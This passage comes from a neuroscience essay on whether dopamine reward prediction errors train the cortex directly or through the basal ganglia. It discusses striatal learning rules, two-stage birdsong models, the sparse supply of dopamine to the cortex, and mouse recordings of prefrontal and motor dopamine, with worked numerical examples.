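| 1 | 0.2 | +0.8 | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| 2 | 0.6 | +0.4 | 0.3 | −0.3 |
| 3 | 0.8 | +0.2 | 0.15 | −0.15 |

The layer correctly predicts no second flash, so the error for lightning is zero. Connections from thunder and rain don't change either, because those inputs were inactive when the layer made its prediction.

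Separate errors let the layer strengthen one connection and weaken another at the same time. If the layer received only the sum of the errors, which is +0.2 in the first storm, it would strengthen both, including the connection to rain, which should weaken. Separate errors also avoid the noise that makes learning from a single broadcast error slow in large networks.

The cortex has more than one layer, and neurons deep inside a network still need errors of their own. In 1999 Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard proposed one solution for the visual cortex. In their model, each area predicts the activity of the area below it, which sends back only the part that the prediction missed. This gives every stage a detailed local error. Even if the algorithm works, real cortical circuits may not calculate such errors.

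Prediction alone gives an animal no reason to seek juice rather than thunder, even if it predicts both equally well. The animal also needs a second system that learns from reward. That system could affect what the cortex learns without sending it an error signal, because an animal's actions determine what it sees and hears. For example, a hungry rat that spends its day near a feeder has more chances to learn the feeder's sounds than those of the far side of the cage.

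### The loop through the basal ganglia

The circuit that could do this starts and ends in the cortex. It works largely by inhibition, so some of its steps have the opposite of the effect one might expect.

1. Cortical neurons whose activity represents the current situation and possible actions excite neurons in the striatum.
2. Some of these striatal neurons belong to the direct pathway and inhibit the basal ganglia's output nuclei. Others belong to the indirect pathway. They inhibit the external globus pallidus, which normally restrains the subthalamic nucleus. With less restraint, the subthalamic nucleus excites the output nuclei.
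3. The output nuclei fire rapidly even at rest, and this firing inhibits the thalamus. The direct pathway reduces the inhibition and the indirect pathway increases it.
4. Where the inhibition falls, the thalamus can excite the frontal cortex, including neurons that represent the action in question. Where it rises, the action is less likely.

In the first step, the striatum condenses information from the cortex. *Learning robust cortico-cortical associations with the basal ganglia* (Hélie, Ell and Ashby, 2014) cites estimates that 5,000 to 30,000 cortical neurons converge on each striatal neuron of the main type. It also describes uncertainty about the last step. Lifting the inhibition might only allow the thalamus to respond to other inputs, such as those from the prefrontal cortex. But many thalamic neurons fire a burst when inhibition ends, so the striatum might also be able to start activity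 in the cortex.

Several of these loops run side by side. One connects motor areas of the cortex with the putamen, another connects the upper outer part of the prefrontal cortex with the caudate nucleus, and a third connects the orbitofrontal cortex with the lower part of the caudate. If the first selects movements, the others may similarly select plans and rules. The loops also exchange information, because some outputs go to cortical areas other than those that supplied the input.

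Most of the basal ganglia's output goes to the frontal cortex. Sensory areas send axons to the striatum but get much less back, so this route is a better candidate for explaining how reward influences planning and action than how it influences early vision or hearing.

Dopamine reaches several parts of the loop, including the thalamus, the external globus pallidus and the subthalamic nucleus. In most models, though, it does its teaching at the synapses from cortex to striatum. Neurons of the direct pathway carry mainly one family of dopamine receptors, called D1, and those of the indirect pathway mainly another, called D2. Mulcahy, Atwood and Kuznetsov (2020), in *Basal ganglia role in learning rewarded actions and executing previously learned choices*, write the learning rules for the two pathways as

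Δw(direct) = λ × RPE × C × S − decay

Δw(indirect) = −λ × RPE × C × S − decay

where RPE is the reward prediction error, C is cortical activity, S is the activity of the striatal neuron and λ is a learning rate. After a better-than-expected outcome, the same situation will activate the direct pathway for that action more strongly. After a disappointment, it will activate the indirect pathway more strongly.

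### How the striatum could train the cortex

So far the loop explains how reward can affect the cortex's activity, but not how it could change the cortex's connections. *A neurobiological theory of automaticity in perceptual categorization* (Ashby, Ennis and Spiering, 2007) proposes a way, using a model of how people come to sort images into categories without effort. The model has two routes from the sensory cortex to the premotor cortex, which prepares responses. The longer, slower route passes through the striatum, globus pallidus and thalamus, and learns quickly with the help of dopamine. The shorter one runs directly between the two cortical areas and learns slowly by a Hebbian rule without dopamine. The longer route controls behavior at first, and the shorter one takes over with practice.

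A Hebbian rule can't learn from feedback by itself. Ashby's laboratory at the University of California, Santa Barbara, explains in *Automaticity* that the rule strengthens active synapses whether the response was right or wrong. Once the striatum has learned which response earns a reward, the loop activates the right premotor neurons more often than the wrong ones. Those premotor neurons then fire soon after the sensory neurons, and the Hebbian rule strengthens the synapses between them, so the cortex learns from reward even though none of its synapses receives a reward signal.

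Suppose a tone means that a rat should press the right-hand of two levers to get juice. In the striatum, the tone activates the direct and indirect pathways for both levers through connections of strength 0.5. The rat expects a reward of 0.5, and its striatal synapses have a learning rate of 0.1. For simplicity, only the pathways for the lever it presses will change.

The rat first presses the left lever and gets nothing, so the error is −0.5. The connection to the left lever's direct pathway falls to 0.45, and the one to its indirect pathway rises to 0.55. The expected reward drops to, say, 0.4. The rat now presses the right lever and gets juice worth 1, so the error is +0.6. The connection to the right lever's direct pathway rises to 0.56, and the one to its indirect pathway falls to 0.44. The next time the tone sounds, the loop will favour the right lever.

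The direct connections within the cortex also changed on these two trials. If each connection grows by 0.01 whenever the tone occurs with its press, both have grown by 0.01, so the cortex still has no preference. A preference develops only as the striatum makes right presses more common. The table is based on the assumption that this happens gradually.

| Trials | Right presses | Left presses | Cortical connection to right afterwards | Cortical connection to left afterwards |
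|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–20 | 10 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 21–40 | 15 | 5 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| 41–100 | 57 | 3 | 0.82 | 0.18 |

After 100 trials, the cortical connections would favour the right lever even if the striatum stopped contributing. Their strengths reflect how often the rat made each response to the tone, which predicts reward well only because the striatum had already learned. The cortex also has to learn slowly, because if its connections had grown quickly over the first few presses, the rat might have settled into whichever habit it started with.

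Mulcahy and colleagues simulated the process with the striatal rules above, a Hebbian rule for the cortex, and two groups of premotor neurons that inhibited each other. Within several trials, the simulated animal consistently chose the rewarded action. After about 40 trials, the connections from cortex to striatum began to weaken, since a fully expected reward produces no error to maintain them. The animal kept choosing correctly because the direct cortical connections had strengthened, and after about 100 trials its choice depended mainly on them.

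On trial 200, the researchers moved the reward to the other action. The striatum began to learn the change quickly, but the animal switched back and forth for about 100 trials, until the cortical connections for the new action were as strong as those for the old one. In another simulation, with settings chosen to imitate Parkinson's disease, the animal kept switching between the two actions until the researchers cut off the basal ganglia's output on trial 150. It soon settled on the rewarded action, but when the reward moved, the animal never adapted, and the connections for the action that was no longer rewarded kept getting stronger.

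These simulations show that the mechanism can work, but not that the brain uses it, because the equations assume that the cortex has no reward term. They also represent each action with only a few groups of neurons and treat premotor cortex and thalamus as a single unit. *Reward-driven adaptation of movements requires strong recurrent basal ganglia–cortical loops* (Leblois, Boraud and Hansel, 2025) extended the approach to reaching movements. In this model, dopamine changes only the synapses from cortex to striatum, and the movement emerges from activity that circulates both around the loop between the basal ganglia and cortex and within the cortex itself.

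Hélie and colleagues generalize the theory to many kinds of skill, including the use of rules. The cortex would store different things depending on which areas the loop connects. Motor areas would store responses, and prefrontal areas would store something more abstract. They doubt that dopamine could train the frontal cortex directly, because it lingers there. Dopamine released after a correct response could still be present when the animal made a mistake, and would then strengthen the synapses that produced the mistake.

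Accounts of how skills become automatic differ. In one that Hélie and colleagues discuss, control passes from one part of the striatum to another, so a well-practised skill still depends on the basal ganglia. *Remembrance of things practiced with fast and slow learning in cortical and subcortical pathways* (Murray and Escola, 2020) instead proposes fast learning in the cortex and slow learning in subcortical pathways. A loop between cortex and striatum therefore doesn't imply that the striatum teaches the cortex. Whether it does depends on which learns first and on whether the skill survives without output from the basal ganglia.

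### Two-stage models of birdsong

Some of the most detailed models of this kind concern zebra finches, which learn their songs from their fathers. An area called HVC keeps time during the song and sends axons to another called RA, which controls the vocal muscles through motor neurons. RA is a rough counterpart of the mammalian motor cortex. A second route runs from HVC through Area X, the part of the basal ganglia specialized for song, and then the thalamus to LMAN, which also connects to RA.

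Early models, including one by Doya and Terrence Sejnowski, sent the reward signal straight to RA, the equivalent of dopamine training the cortex directly. *Weight Transfer in the Reinforcement Learning Model of Songbird Acquisition* (Tran and Koulakov, 2024) instead sends the signal to Area X, where later experiments suggested it arrives. In this model, synapses from HVC to Area X change according to an eligibility trace multiplied by how much the reward exceeded its average. Synapses from HVC to RA change according to the activity of the two neurons and its timing, with no reward term.

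The simulated bird practised its song 20,000 times. Stopping reward learning early in training impaired the final song, but cutting the link from Area X to RA after 5,000 repetitions did not, because RA had already learned enough by then. The two-stage model performed slightly worse than the earlier models with reward in RA, but it matches the bird's anatomy better.

Sankar, Suryawanshi and colleagues (2026), in *Dual pathway architecture in songbirds enables robust sensorimotor learning*, suggest a possible benefit of a second stage. A learner that keeps only small improvements can get stuck with a mediocre song that no small change makes better. In their model, the synapses from HVC to the basal ganglia also shift at random overnight, which can move the learner away from such a song. Meanwhile, the direct pathway to RA slowly builds up the patterns the bird has been producing. This combination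 found the best song more reliably than standard reinforcement learning.

They also silenced the basal ganglia's input to RA at different ages. When they silenced it 40 days after hatching, near the start of practice, the simulated bird never learned to sing well. Silencing it at 70 days reduced the share of simulations that learned successfully from 91% to 80%, and silencing it at 100 days made almost no difference to song quality. Silencing the direct pathway instead, at either 70 or 100 days, reduced the success rate to zero.

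In both models, the basal ganglia influence RA by making its neurons fire, and a roughly Hebbian rule does the rest. Teşileanu, Ölveczky and Balasubramanian (2017), in *Rules and mechanisms for efficient two-stage learning in neural circuits*, give the basal ganglia a more direct role. They call LMAN the "tutor" and RA the "student", and a synapse from HVC neuron i to RA neuron j changes as

dWᵢⱼ/dt = η c̃ᵢ (gⱼ − θ)

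Here c̃ᵢ is a weighted record of the HVC neuron's recent activity, gⱼ is the tutor's input to that RA neuron, θ is a threshold, and η is a learning rate. In the simplest version of the rule, recently active synapses strengthen when the tutor's input is above the threshold and weaken when it is below.

The tutor's input sets both the direction and the size of the change, so it is a teaching signal in the full sense, although it isn't dopamine. It can differ from one RA neuron to the next. With a threshold of 50 spikes per second, an input of 60 to one neuron and 40 to another would strengthen the first neuron's active synapses and weaken the second's. A single broadcast signal can't do that unless something else distinguishes the neurons.

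The tutor still has to learn what each neuron should do, and Teşileanu and colleagues show that it can do so by trying variations and using a single reward signal. The slow search for which neurons deserve credit therefore remains, but it takes place in the basal ganglia circuit. The best tutor averages errors over a period that suits the student's learning rule. In their simulations, too short a period often disrupted learning altogether, and too long a period slowed it down.

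Birdsong is a favourable case for two-stage learning because the circuit is devoted to one skill, the bird practises that skill thousands of times, and the song hardly changes once learned. Mammals use the same loops for many tasks and often have to change their behaviour after a few trials. RA also lacks the layers of the neocortex, so a rule that works there may not apply to a mammal's frontal cortex.

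### What dopamine in the cortex might do instead

In this theory, prediction and two-stage training account for all learning in the cortex, so dopamine has no teaching role there. The most serious objection is that the frontal cortex has dopamine fibres and receptors, which seem unlikely to be there for no purpose.

But dopamine could have other uses. In *Dopamine and Cognitive Control in Prefrontal Cortex*, Ott and Nieder (2019) argue that it controls how the prefrontal cortex handles information from moment to moment. They suggest it helps the region let in relevant sights and sounds, hold them in working memory (the short-term store for information in use), and pass decisions on to motor areas.

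Some of the evidence comes from monkeys that had to detect faint shapes on a screen while experimenters applied tiny amounts of dopamine beside single prefrontal neurons. In one group of neurons, dopamine reduced background firing but left the response to the shape intact, making the response easier to distinguish from noise. In another group, it raised the gain, multiplying the neurons' responses. With a gain of 1.5, for example, a neuron that fires 4 spikes per second without a shape and 10 with one would fire 6 and 15.

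Working memory may depend on groups of neurons that keep one another active after a stimulus has gone. In computer models, such a network has a quiet state and an active one, and D1 receptors make the active state more stable by strengthening both the excitation within the group and the inhibition around it. D2 receptors would make it easier to switch from one memory to another. This contrast between the receptors may be too simple, because Ott and Nieder also report that stimulating D2 receptors strengthened memory-related firing in monkeys.

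Moderate stimulation of dopamine D1 receptors sharpened neurons' memory for a location, while strong stimulation damaged it. This makes sense if dopamine acts as a setting that works best at a moderate level. It would be odd for a teaching signal, because a larger error should produce a larger change.

A change in gain could still affect learning. If a Hebbian synapse changes in proportion to the firing rates of both neurons, and dopamine raises the receiving neuron's rate from 10 to 15 spikes per second, the synapse changes 50% more, whether the animal's last choice was good or bad. Dopamine would then control how much the cortex learns at a given time, without indicating what the cortex got right or wrong.

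Dopamine's timing is a problem for part of this reply. Hélie and colleagues reject dopamine as a teacher of the frontal cortex because its level there changes slowly, but a slow signal seems equally unsuited to gating, which must let in one sight and keep out the next. Ott and Nieder acknowledge this as the main argument against gating, but answer that the dopamine signal may begin at a precise moment even if it ends slowly, and that the fast excitatory inputs could supply the rest of the timing. A teaching signal could begin just as precisely, so their answer also weakens the case that cortical dopamine is too slow to teach. Dopamine's proposed role in stabilizing working memory avoids the problem because it requires only a suitable level of dopamine over several seconds.

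Ott and Nieder also report results that are hard to explain if dopamine's role is purely moment-to-moment. When experimenters blocked D1 receptors in monkeys' prefrontal cortex, the animals had trouble learning which way to look after seeing a new picture, but they still responded fairly well to familiar ones. Blocking D2 receptors also impaired new learning. If dopamine only kept pictures in memory until it was time to respond, responses to familiar pictures should have suffered about as much as responses to new ones. Learning a new association may place heavier demands on working memory, or dopamine may have to be present for the synapses to change. Blocking the receptors, like other ways of removing dopamine, can't distinguish these possibilities from dopamine teaching the cortex.

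## How much dopamine reaches the cortex and what it signals

Measurements of dopamine in the cortex address the first two of the four tests, whether the signal arrives and whether it carries an error. Parts of the frontal cortex probably get enough dopamine to pass the first test, although they get far less than the striatum. In the few recordings from the cortex, however, the dopamine signal looks little like a prediction error.

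### A thin supply

*Whole-Brain Confocal Imaging Provides an Accurate Global View* (Zhou, 2025) argues that most pictures of dopamine axons in the cortex give a misleading idea of how many there are. Researchers studying the cortex usually adjust the microscope until the axons there look bright, a setting that would overexpose the striatum. Zhou instead photographed a whole lengthwise section of one mouse brain at a single setting, after staining it for tyrosine hydroxylase, an enzyme that neurons need to make dopamine. The stain was intense in the striatum and barely visible in the cortex. Even this faint staining may overstate the cortex's dopamine supply, because neurons that make noradrenaline, a related messenger, contain the same enzyme.

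Zhou cites chemical measurements from rodents and humans in which striatal tissue contained about 70 times as much dopamine as frontal cortex tissue.

Researchers have also counted varicosities, the small swellings along an axon that store and release dopamine. A 1987 count by Laurent Descarries and colleagues, cited in the review article *Dopamine anatomy*, found about 1.3 million per cubic millimetre in layer V (the fifth of the cortex's six layers, counting down from the surface) of the rat's medial prefrontal cortex. A cubic millimetre of rodent cortex holds roughly a billion synapses, so there is only one dopamine varicosity for every several hundred synapses. If the varicosities were scattered at random, each would be about 5 micrometres from its nearest neighbour, several times the width of a dendritic spine.

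In monkeys the gaps can be wider still. Spühler and Hauri (2013), in *Decoding the Dopamine Signal in Macaque Prefrontal Cortex*, used measurements from area 10, at the front of the brain, where neighbouring release sites are 9 micrometres apart on average, or about 200,000 per cubic millimetre. In the striatum, by contrast, practically everything lies within 1 micrometre of a dopamine varicosity. The rat and monkey counts come from different layers and areas, so they don't show that monkeys have less cortical dopamine overall.

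### An uneven map

In rats, most cortical dopamine axons are in the prefrontal cortex and the cingulate cortex, which lies along the inner face of each hemisphere. The rest are spread thinly over other areas, with a few even in the primary visual cortex, the first cortical stage of vision. *Dopaminergic innervation of the primary visual cortex in the rat* (1987) traced the visual cortex axons to the VTA and located them mainly in the two deepest layers.

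In monkeys and humans, dopamine axons cover much more of the cortex, including the motor areas and large parts of the temporal lobe. *Light and electron microscopic characterization of dopamine‐immunoreactive axons in human cerebral cortex* describes dopamine fibres throughout temporal tissue that surgeons had removed to reach tumours or treat epilepsy. There were more fibres in the upper and deep layers than in the middle layers.

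The most complete map for a primate comes from Zubair, Murris and colleagues (2021), in *Divergent Whole Brain Projections from the Ventral Midbrain in Macaques*. They injected a virus into and around the VTA of three monkeys. The virus made infected neurons produce a red protein, which spread to the ends of their axons. About 40 days later, they graded the density of stained axons in each brain area from 0 to 4.

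The orbitofrontal cortex had dense staining in all three animals. Staining in other areas depended on where the injection landed. In two monkeys, the injection covered the outer side of the VTA and spilled into the substantia nigra, and both had dense staining in the striatum and patches graded up to 4 in the primary motor cortex. The third monkey's injection was closer to the midline. It had almost no staining in the motor cortex, but its anterior cingulate and upper prefrontal areas were full of stained axons.

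Primary visual and auditory cortex had few or no stained axons in the first two monkeys, and somewhat more in the third. However, one monkey had dense patches in the touch areas, which receive signals from the skin and muscles. The dopamine supply is therefore thin in the early stages of vision and hearing, but not necessarily in every primary sensory area.

The virus also infected neurons that don't make dopamine, which weakens the map. Of the infected cells that Zubair and colleagues checked, 76% and 79% contained tyrosine hydroxylase in the first two monkeys, but only 37% did in the third, where the injection had also reached part of the thalamus. Some of that animal's prefrontal staining may therefore belong to thalamic axons. Few cortical axons stained for both the red protein and tyrosine hydroxylase, but the double stain was probably at fault, because few axons stained for both in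 the striatum either, which certainly has dopamine axons.

Dopamine receptors are more widespread in the cortex than the axons that release dopamine. *Comparative distributions of dopamine D-1 and D-2 receptors in the cerebral cortex* reports D1 receptors in every region and layer examined in rats, cats and monkeys, including the primary visual cortex. Densities were higher in cats and monkeys than in rats. The review *Is There Evidence for a Rostral-Caudal Gradient in Fronto-Striatal Loops* reports that the human frontal cortex has more dopamine receptors than most other parts of the cortex. If dopamine has little influence on early vision, the reason is more likely a shortage of axons to release it than a lack of receptors.

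Given this map, the claim that dopamine trains the cortex is anatomically reasonable for prefrontal and motor areas but much less so for early visual and auditory areas. The differences between the three monkeys also suggest that separate groups of midbrain neurons supply different cortical areas. If so, those areas may receive different signals.

### Why a sparse supply can still matter

Zhou's ratio of 70 to 1 measures how much dopamine the tissue contains. Most of that is in storage inside axons, where it can't act on a receptor. What matters to a receptor is the concentration just outside the neuron, which depends on how fast axons release dopamine and how fast the tissue removes it. In the simplest description, the concentration C changes as

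dC/dt = R − kC

where R is the rate of release and k is the rate of removal. When release is steady, C settles at R/k. Suppose the cortex releases 70 times less dopamine than the striatum but also removes it 10 times more slowly. The concentration outside its neurons would then be only 7 times lower.

Dopamine is indeed removed more slowly in the prefrontal cortex than in the striatum, though the factor of 10 is only for illustration. Axons in the striatum carry many copies of the dopamine transporter, a protein that pulls dopamine back in. The review *Monoaminergic Modulation of Learning and Cognitive Function in the Prefrontal Cortex* explains that prefrontal axons have few. The noradrenaline transporter removes most of the dopamine there, and dopamine spreads further and lasts longer before it is removed.

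Spühler and Hauri simulated dopamine levels in a cube of prefrontal tissue 64 micrometres wide, with release sites placed at the density they had measured. At an ordinary background firing rate of 5.6 spikes per second, dopamine settled at an average of 26 nanomolar (billionths of a mole per litre). It ranged from 250 nanomolar beside a release site to 9.5 nanomolar where there were the fewest release sites nearby. D1 receptors in their more sensitive state respond at around 10 nanomolar, so nearly every point in the cube had enough dopamine to activate them.

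They then changed the firing of some release sites for 150 milliseconds. The table gives the average change in dopamine from the background level.

| Share of sites that change | Burst at 26 spikes per second | Burst at 15 spikes per second | Complete pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +6.3% | +2.9% | −1.7% |
| 25% | +15.5% | +7.2% | −4.2% |
| 50% | +31.2% | +14.4% | −8.5% |

Spühler and Hauri propose that cortical neurons detect these relative changes and use them as a graded teaching signal. This is plausible for bursts, at least if many dopamine neurons fire together. Pauses are harder to explain, because a synapse must be able to detect the fall in dopamine that signals a disappointment, and the average fall was under 10% even with half the sites silent.

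The slow removal that helps dopamine spread also makes the dips shallow. Spühler and Hauri set k at 1.5 per second. By the equation above, if every site in the tissue stopped releasing dopamine for 150 milliseconds, the level would fall by 20%. With removal 10 times faster, it would fall by 90%. The same neurons could therefore send a cortical area a clear signal when an outcome is better than expected but only a faint one when it is worse, unless the pauses lasted much longer.

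Hélie and colleagues object that dopamine lingers too long in the frontal cortex to teach it. Whether this objection holds depends on the same rate. At 1.5 per second, half the extra dopamine from a burst is gone in just under half a second, and almost none remains after five seconds, when the animal may be on its next attempt. At a tenth of that rate, nearly half would remain after five seconds, and the objection would hold. The rate used in the simulation came from earlier work and was not tested there.

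A brief event can produce a measurable dopamine signal in the cortex. Bouchard, Boutin and colleagues (2026), in *Region-specific weighting of sensory intensity and reward prediction error by dopamine signals*, put a fluorescent dopamine sensor in the medial prefrontal cortex of mice and made midbrain dopamine neurons respond to light. A single 10-millisecond flash produced a detectable rise in dopamine. Such sensors also react somewhat to noradrenaline, so the researchers silenced the noradrenaline neurons in other mice while giving them water or a puff of air. The prefrontal signal shrank only a little, so most of it was dopamine.

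In *Synapse-like specializations at dopamine release sites orchestrate efficient and precise neuromodulatory signaling*, Bulumulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026) challenge the simulation's assumption that dopamine drifts through the tissue and reaches all receptors alike. They grew dopamine neurons together with neurons from the cortex or striatum on a film that lights up where dopamine appears. Only about a third of the varicosities released any dopamine, and those were mostly the ones touching another neuron's cell body or dendrites. Varicosities that touched glia, the brain's supporting cells, did not release it.

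The axons also seemed to grow towards cells that have dopamine receptors. In the cultures with cortical neurons, 97% of the signal from nuclei of cells that make D1 receptors lay within 2 micrometres of a dopamine axon, compared with 56% for all cells. In mouse brain tissue, including the prefrontal cortex, D1 and D2 receptors formed small clusters that tended to be near dopamine varicosities, and the clusters next to a varicosity were larger.

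If this arrangement is common in the living cortex, the average concentration of dopamine is a poor guide to its effect. A neuron with a varicosity against its cell body might get a strong, fast signal even in a region that Zhou's method would show as nearly empty. Its neighbours might get almost none, and the anatomical counts would overstate the number of working release sites threefold. However, the evidence on release comes largely from neurons grown in a dish, which form contacts very readily.

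### The argument from conflicting results

Zhou's second reason for thinking that cortical dopamine is weak is that experimenters have applied dopamine to pyramidal neurons, the main excitatory neurons of the cortex, for decades without agreeing on what it does. Some found that it excites them, and others found that it inhibits them. One influential review concluded that dopamine is neither excitatory nor inhibitory. Zhou objects that a substance that affects a neuron's activity must either excite or inhibit it, and suggests that the real effects are too small to measure reliably.

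Inconsistent results could come from small effects or from large effects that depend on circumstances. *The role of dopamine-sensitive motor cortical circuits* (Gorkowska-Nosal, Drwiega and colleagues, 2026) describes two separate populations of neurons in the motor cortex of mice. Those with D1 receptors are mostly in the deep layers, and those with D2 receptors are mostly in the upper layers. Both populations include pyramidal and inhibitory neurons. When dopamine excites an inhibitory neuron, that neuron quiets the pyramidal neurons it contacts, so the outcome depends on which cells an experimenter reaches.

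The effect also depends on the dose, as it did for D1 receptors in the monkey experiments that Ott and Nieder review. It depends on the neuron's other input as well, because a change in gain has a large effect on a busy neuron but little on a quiet one. Such a change can't be classified simply as excitation or inhibition.

Zhou's argument applies more strongly to experiments in which researchers supplied the dopamine or the drug. These experiments show that cortical neurons can respond to dopamine, but not that the brain's own sparse axons release enough of it to cause the same response. Testing that would require activating or removing those axons. The flash of light in the study by Bouchard and colleagues shows that dopamine arrived, but not that neurons responded to it.

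### Prefrontal dopamine and unexpected events

Prefrontal and motor cortex pass the first test, with qualifications. The second test requires cortical dopamine to respond differently to surprising and predicted rewards, and to fall when a reward is worse than expected.

Bouchard and colleagues compared these cases in the cortex and the striatum of the same animals. In seven mice, they recorded simultaneously from the dorsal striatum, the outer part of the nucleus accumbens, the medial prefrontal cortex and the basolateral amygdala, a region beneath the cortex that is important for learning about danger and reward. The thirsty mice, with their heads held still, first learned that a 1.5-second tone predicted a drop of water. The researchers then added trials with water but no tone, trials with the tone but no water, and puffs of air that came either without warning or in place of the expected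 water.

Striatal dopamine largely behaved as the theory predicts when the outcome was water or no water. It rose more for unannounced water than for water after the tone, and it fell below baseline when the expected water didn't come. Prefrontal dopamine rose for water with or without the tone, with no reliable difference between the two, and it also rose when the expected water didn't come.

The air puff raised dopamine in all four regions, although it made the mice less eager to lick on later trials and should have produced a negative error. The puff raised dopamine less than water did in the striatum, but more than water did in the prefrontal cortex.

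To explain the pattern, Bouchard and colleagues described each response as a mixture of two components:

dopamine response = βS × S + βR × R

S is the physical intensity of the event, which is the same whether or not the animal expected it, and R is the reward prediction error. The weights βS and βR measure how much each contributes in a given region. The weight on intensity was about the same everywhere, while the weight on the error was smaller in the prefrontal cortex and amygdala than in the striatum.

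A made-up example shows why this can reverse the order of the responses. The water has an intensity of 0.2 and the puff 0.8. An unannounced drop of water has a reward error of 1. After the tone, the mouse expects a reward of 0.8, so the error is 0.2 if the water comes and −0.8 if it doesn't. For simplicity, the puff has no reward error. Intensity has a weight of 0.5 in both regions, but the error has a weight of 1 in the first region and 0.1 in the second.

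| Event | Intensity | Error | Response with error weight 1 | Response with error weight 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unannounced water | 0.2 | 1 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| Announced water | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.12 |
| No water after the tone | 0 | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.08 |
| Air puff | 0.8 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The first region resembles the striatum, with a larger response to water than to the puff and a clear dip when the water is missing. In the second, the puff produces the largest response, and announced and unannounced water produce nearly the same response, as in the prefrontal cortex.

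The example predicts a slight dip in the second region when the water doesn't come, but prefrontal dopamine rose, so the explanation may also be wrong on this point. Nothing touched the mouse at that moment, so physical intensity can't account for the rise, and a negative error should have reduced it. The response may reflect surprise, which is large whether the outcome is better or worse than expected. Bouchard and colleagues tried to keep novelty and surprise low by training the mice thoroughly, but they didn't include either as a separate component.

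They also caution that dopamine changed more slowly in the prefrontal cortex and amygdala than in the striatum, which could have hidden a brief dip. To check whether their way of setting the baseline had created the difference, they examined the raw signal over whole trials and found that it returned to baseline before the next trial. This rules out a build-up from trial to trial, but a brief dip could still have gone undetected. A slow decline after the tone might also have raised the readings a second and a half later, when the water was due.

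Slowness is a much poorer explanation for the response to the air puff. Neither the puff nor the unannounced water followed a tone, so no earlier response could have carried over, yet prefrontal dopamine still rose more for the puff. It is less clear whether this means that prefrontal dopamine responds more strongly to intense events, because a puff of air and a drop of water have no common scale, and Bouchard and colleagues assumed that the puff was the stronger stimulus.

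A second experiment avoided this difficulty by changing only the amount of water, from 0.3 to 10 microlitres, in six of the mice. Dopamine rose more for the largest drop than for the smallest in every region, including the prefrontal cortex, but it followed the amount much less consistently there. Prefrontal dopamine therefore carries some information about reward. Since all these drops came without warning, a larger one was both a larger reward and a larger positive prediction error, and the result doesn't show which of the two the dopamine reflected.

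Before any event, random fluctuations in dopamine tended to coincide between the two parts of the striatum and between the prefrontal cortex and amygdala, but not between the striatum and the prefrontal cortex. This is hard to reconcile with the original idea of Montague and colleagues that dopamine neurons send one error signal to targets throughout the forebrain.

The overall prefrontal signal is not a reward prediction error. It does not reliably depend on expectation, and it rises rather than falls when an expected reward is missing. It would be better suited to marking that something important has just happened, which could direct attention or make the synapses active at that moment easier to change. However, the sensor averages over hundreds of micrometres of tissue, and studies that imaged single axons have found that they respond differently to pleasant and unpleasant events. A minority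 of prefrontal axons could therefore carry a prediction error that is lost in the average.

### Motor dopamine, movement and skill

The primary motor cortex, or M1, controls voluntary movement. Gorkowska-Nosal and colleagues measured dopamine in its forelimb area while 27 mice learned to move a joystick for water, which came one second after a large enough movement. Dopamine rose during the movement and again when the mouse drank. The first rise was bigger for larger, faster movements. When the mice had to push 3 millimetres further for the same reward, the average dopamine response stayed the same, so the first rise didn't depend on effort itself.

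The second rise followed the water. Movements that earned nothing produced only the first rise. When the researchers delayed the water from one second to three, dopamine fell when the mice expected the water and rose again when it came. In 17 mice, they withheld the water altogether, and dopamine slowly returned to its starting level.

The dopamine signal differed from a prediction error in two ways. After days of training, the mice expected the water, so a prediction error signal would have responded little to it. The response shrank slightly in mice with the sensor in a deep layer, but not in those with the sensor in the upper layers. When the water didn't come, dopamine returned to baseline, whereas a prediction error signal would have dropped below it.

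Neither difference is decisive. In the experiment by Bouchard and colleagues, even striatal dopamine rose for announced water. The test is whether dopamine rises more when the water is a surprise, and the joystick task had no such trials. The missing dip could also be an artefact, because the movement had already raised dopamine and a pause in firing might only have made it fall a little faster. The results fit a reward signal better than an error signal, but they don't exclude a small error component.

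A plain reward signal could still guide learning, though less well than a prediction error. Suppose one movement earns water on 80% of attempts and another on 20%, and each reward strengthens the connections for that movement by 0.01. After 100 attempts at each, the first set of connections has gained 0.8 and the second 0.2. The better movement is ahead, but the connections for the worse one have also strengthened, and both sets will keep strengthening as long as the rewards continue. With a prediction error, the connections stop strengthening once the animal fully expects the reward, and they weaken when it gets less than it expected.

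The rise in dopamine during movement coincided almost exactly with the activity of the neurons that respond to dopamine, and it came whether or not the movement succeeded. If that dopamine strengthened recently active synapses, it would favour vigorous movements, including useless ones. The dopamine that came with the water arrived a second or more after the movement, which is within the window that Yagishita and colleagues found in the striatum. It would help assign credit if synapses in M1 keep an eligibility trace for that long.

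Recordings of this kind don't show which midbrain neurons sent the signal. In *Motor skill learning and reward consumption differentially affect VTA activation*, Leemburg, Canonica and Luft (2018) injected a blue dye into M1 in rats, and the dye travelled back along the axons to the cell bodies in the VTA. The rats then learned to reach through a slot for a food pellet. An hour after the last session, the researchers looked for c-fos, a protein that many neurons make after a period of strong activity.

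In eight rats that were learning the skill, 25% of the dyed neurons on the trained side of the brain were dopamine neurons with c-fos, compared with 5% on the untrained side. The figure was 10% in rats that got a pellet without reaching for it whenever a learning partner earned one, and 3% in rats that had neither training nor food. The dyed dopamine neurons showed no increase in eight rats that had trained for seven days and stopped improving, or in six that never learned the task. Dopamine neurons without dye, which project elsewhere, responded to food regardless of how the rat had obtained it.

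The success rates weaken the case for reading this as a prediction error, although rewards are surprising while an animal learns and familiar afterwards. Successful learners got the pellet on 29% of attempts in the final session, and practised rats on 41%. If a rat expects its usual success rate, each success produces an error of 0.71 for a learner and 0.59 for a practised rat. Averaged over all attempts, these errors come to 0.21 for learners and 0.24 for practised rats. The practised rats should therefore have been surprised by rewards at least as much as the learners, yet their neurons showed no increase.

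The M1-projecting neurons could still carry a prediction error if a rat's expectations lag behind its performance. A learner that expects to succeed on 15% of attempts but succeeds on 29% has more good surprises than bad ones, whereas a practised rat has equal amounts of both. But the error would have to concern the success of one forelimb's movements rather than reward in general. The partners that received free pellets had the same improvement in food supply, yet their M1-projecting neurons showed no reliable increase. A general reward error should also have reached both sides of the brain.

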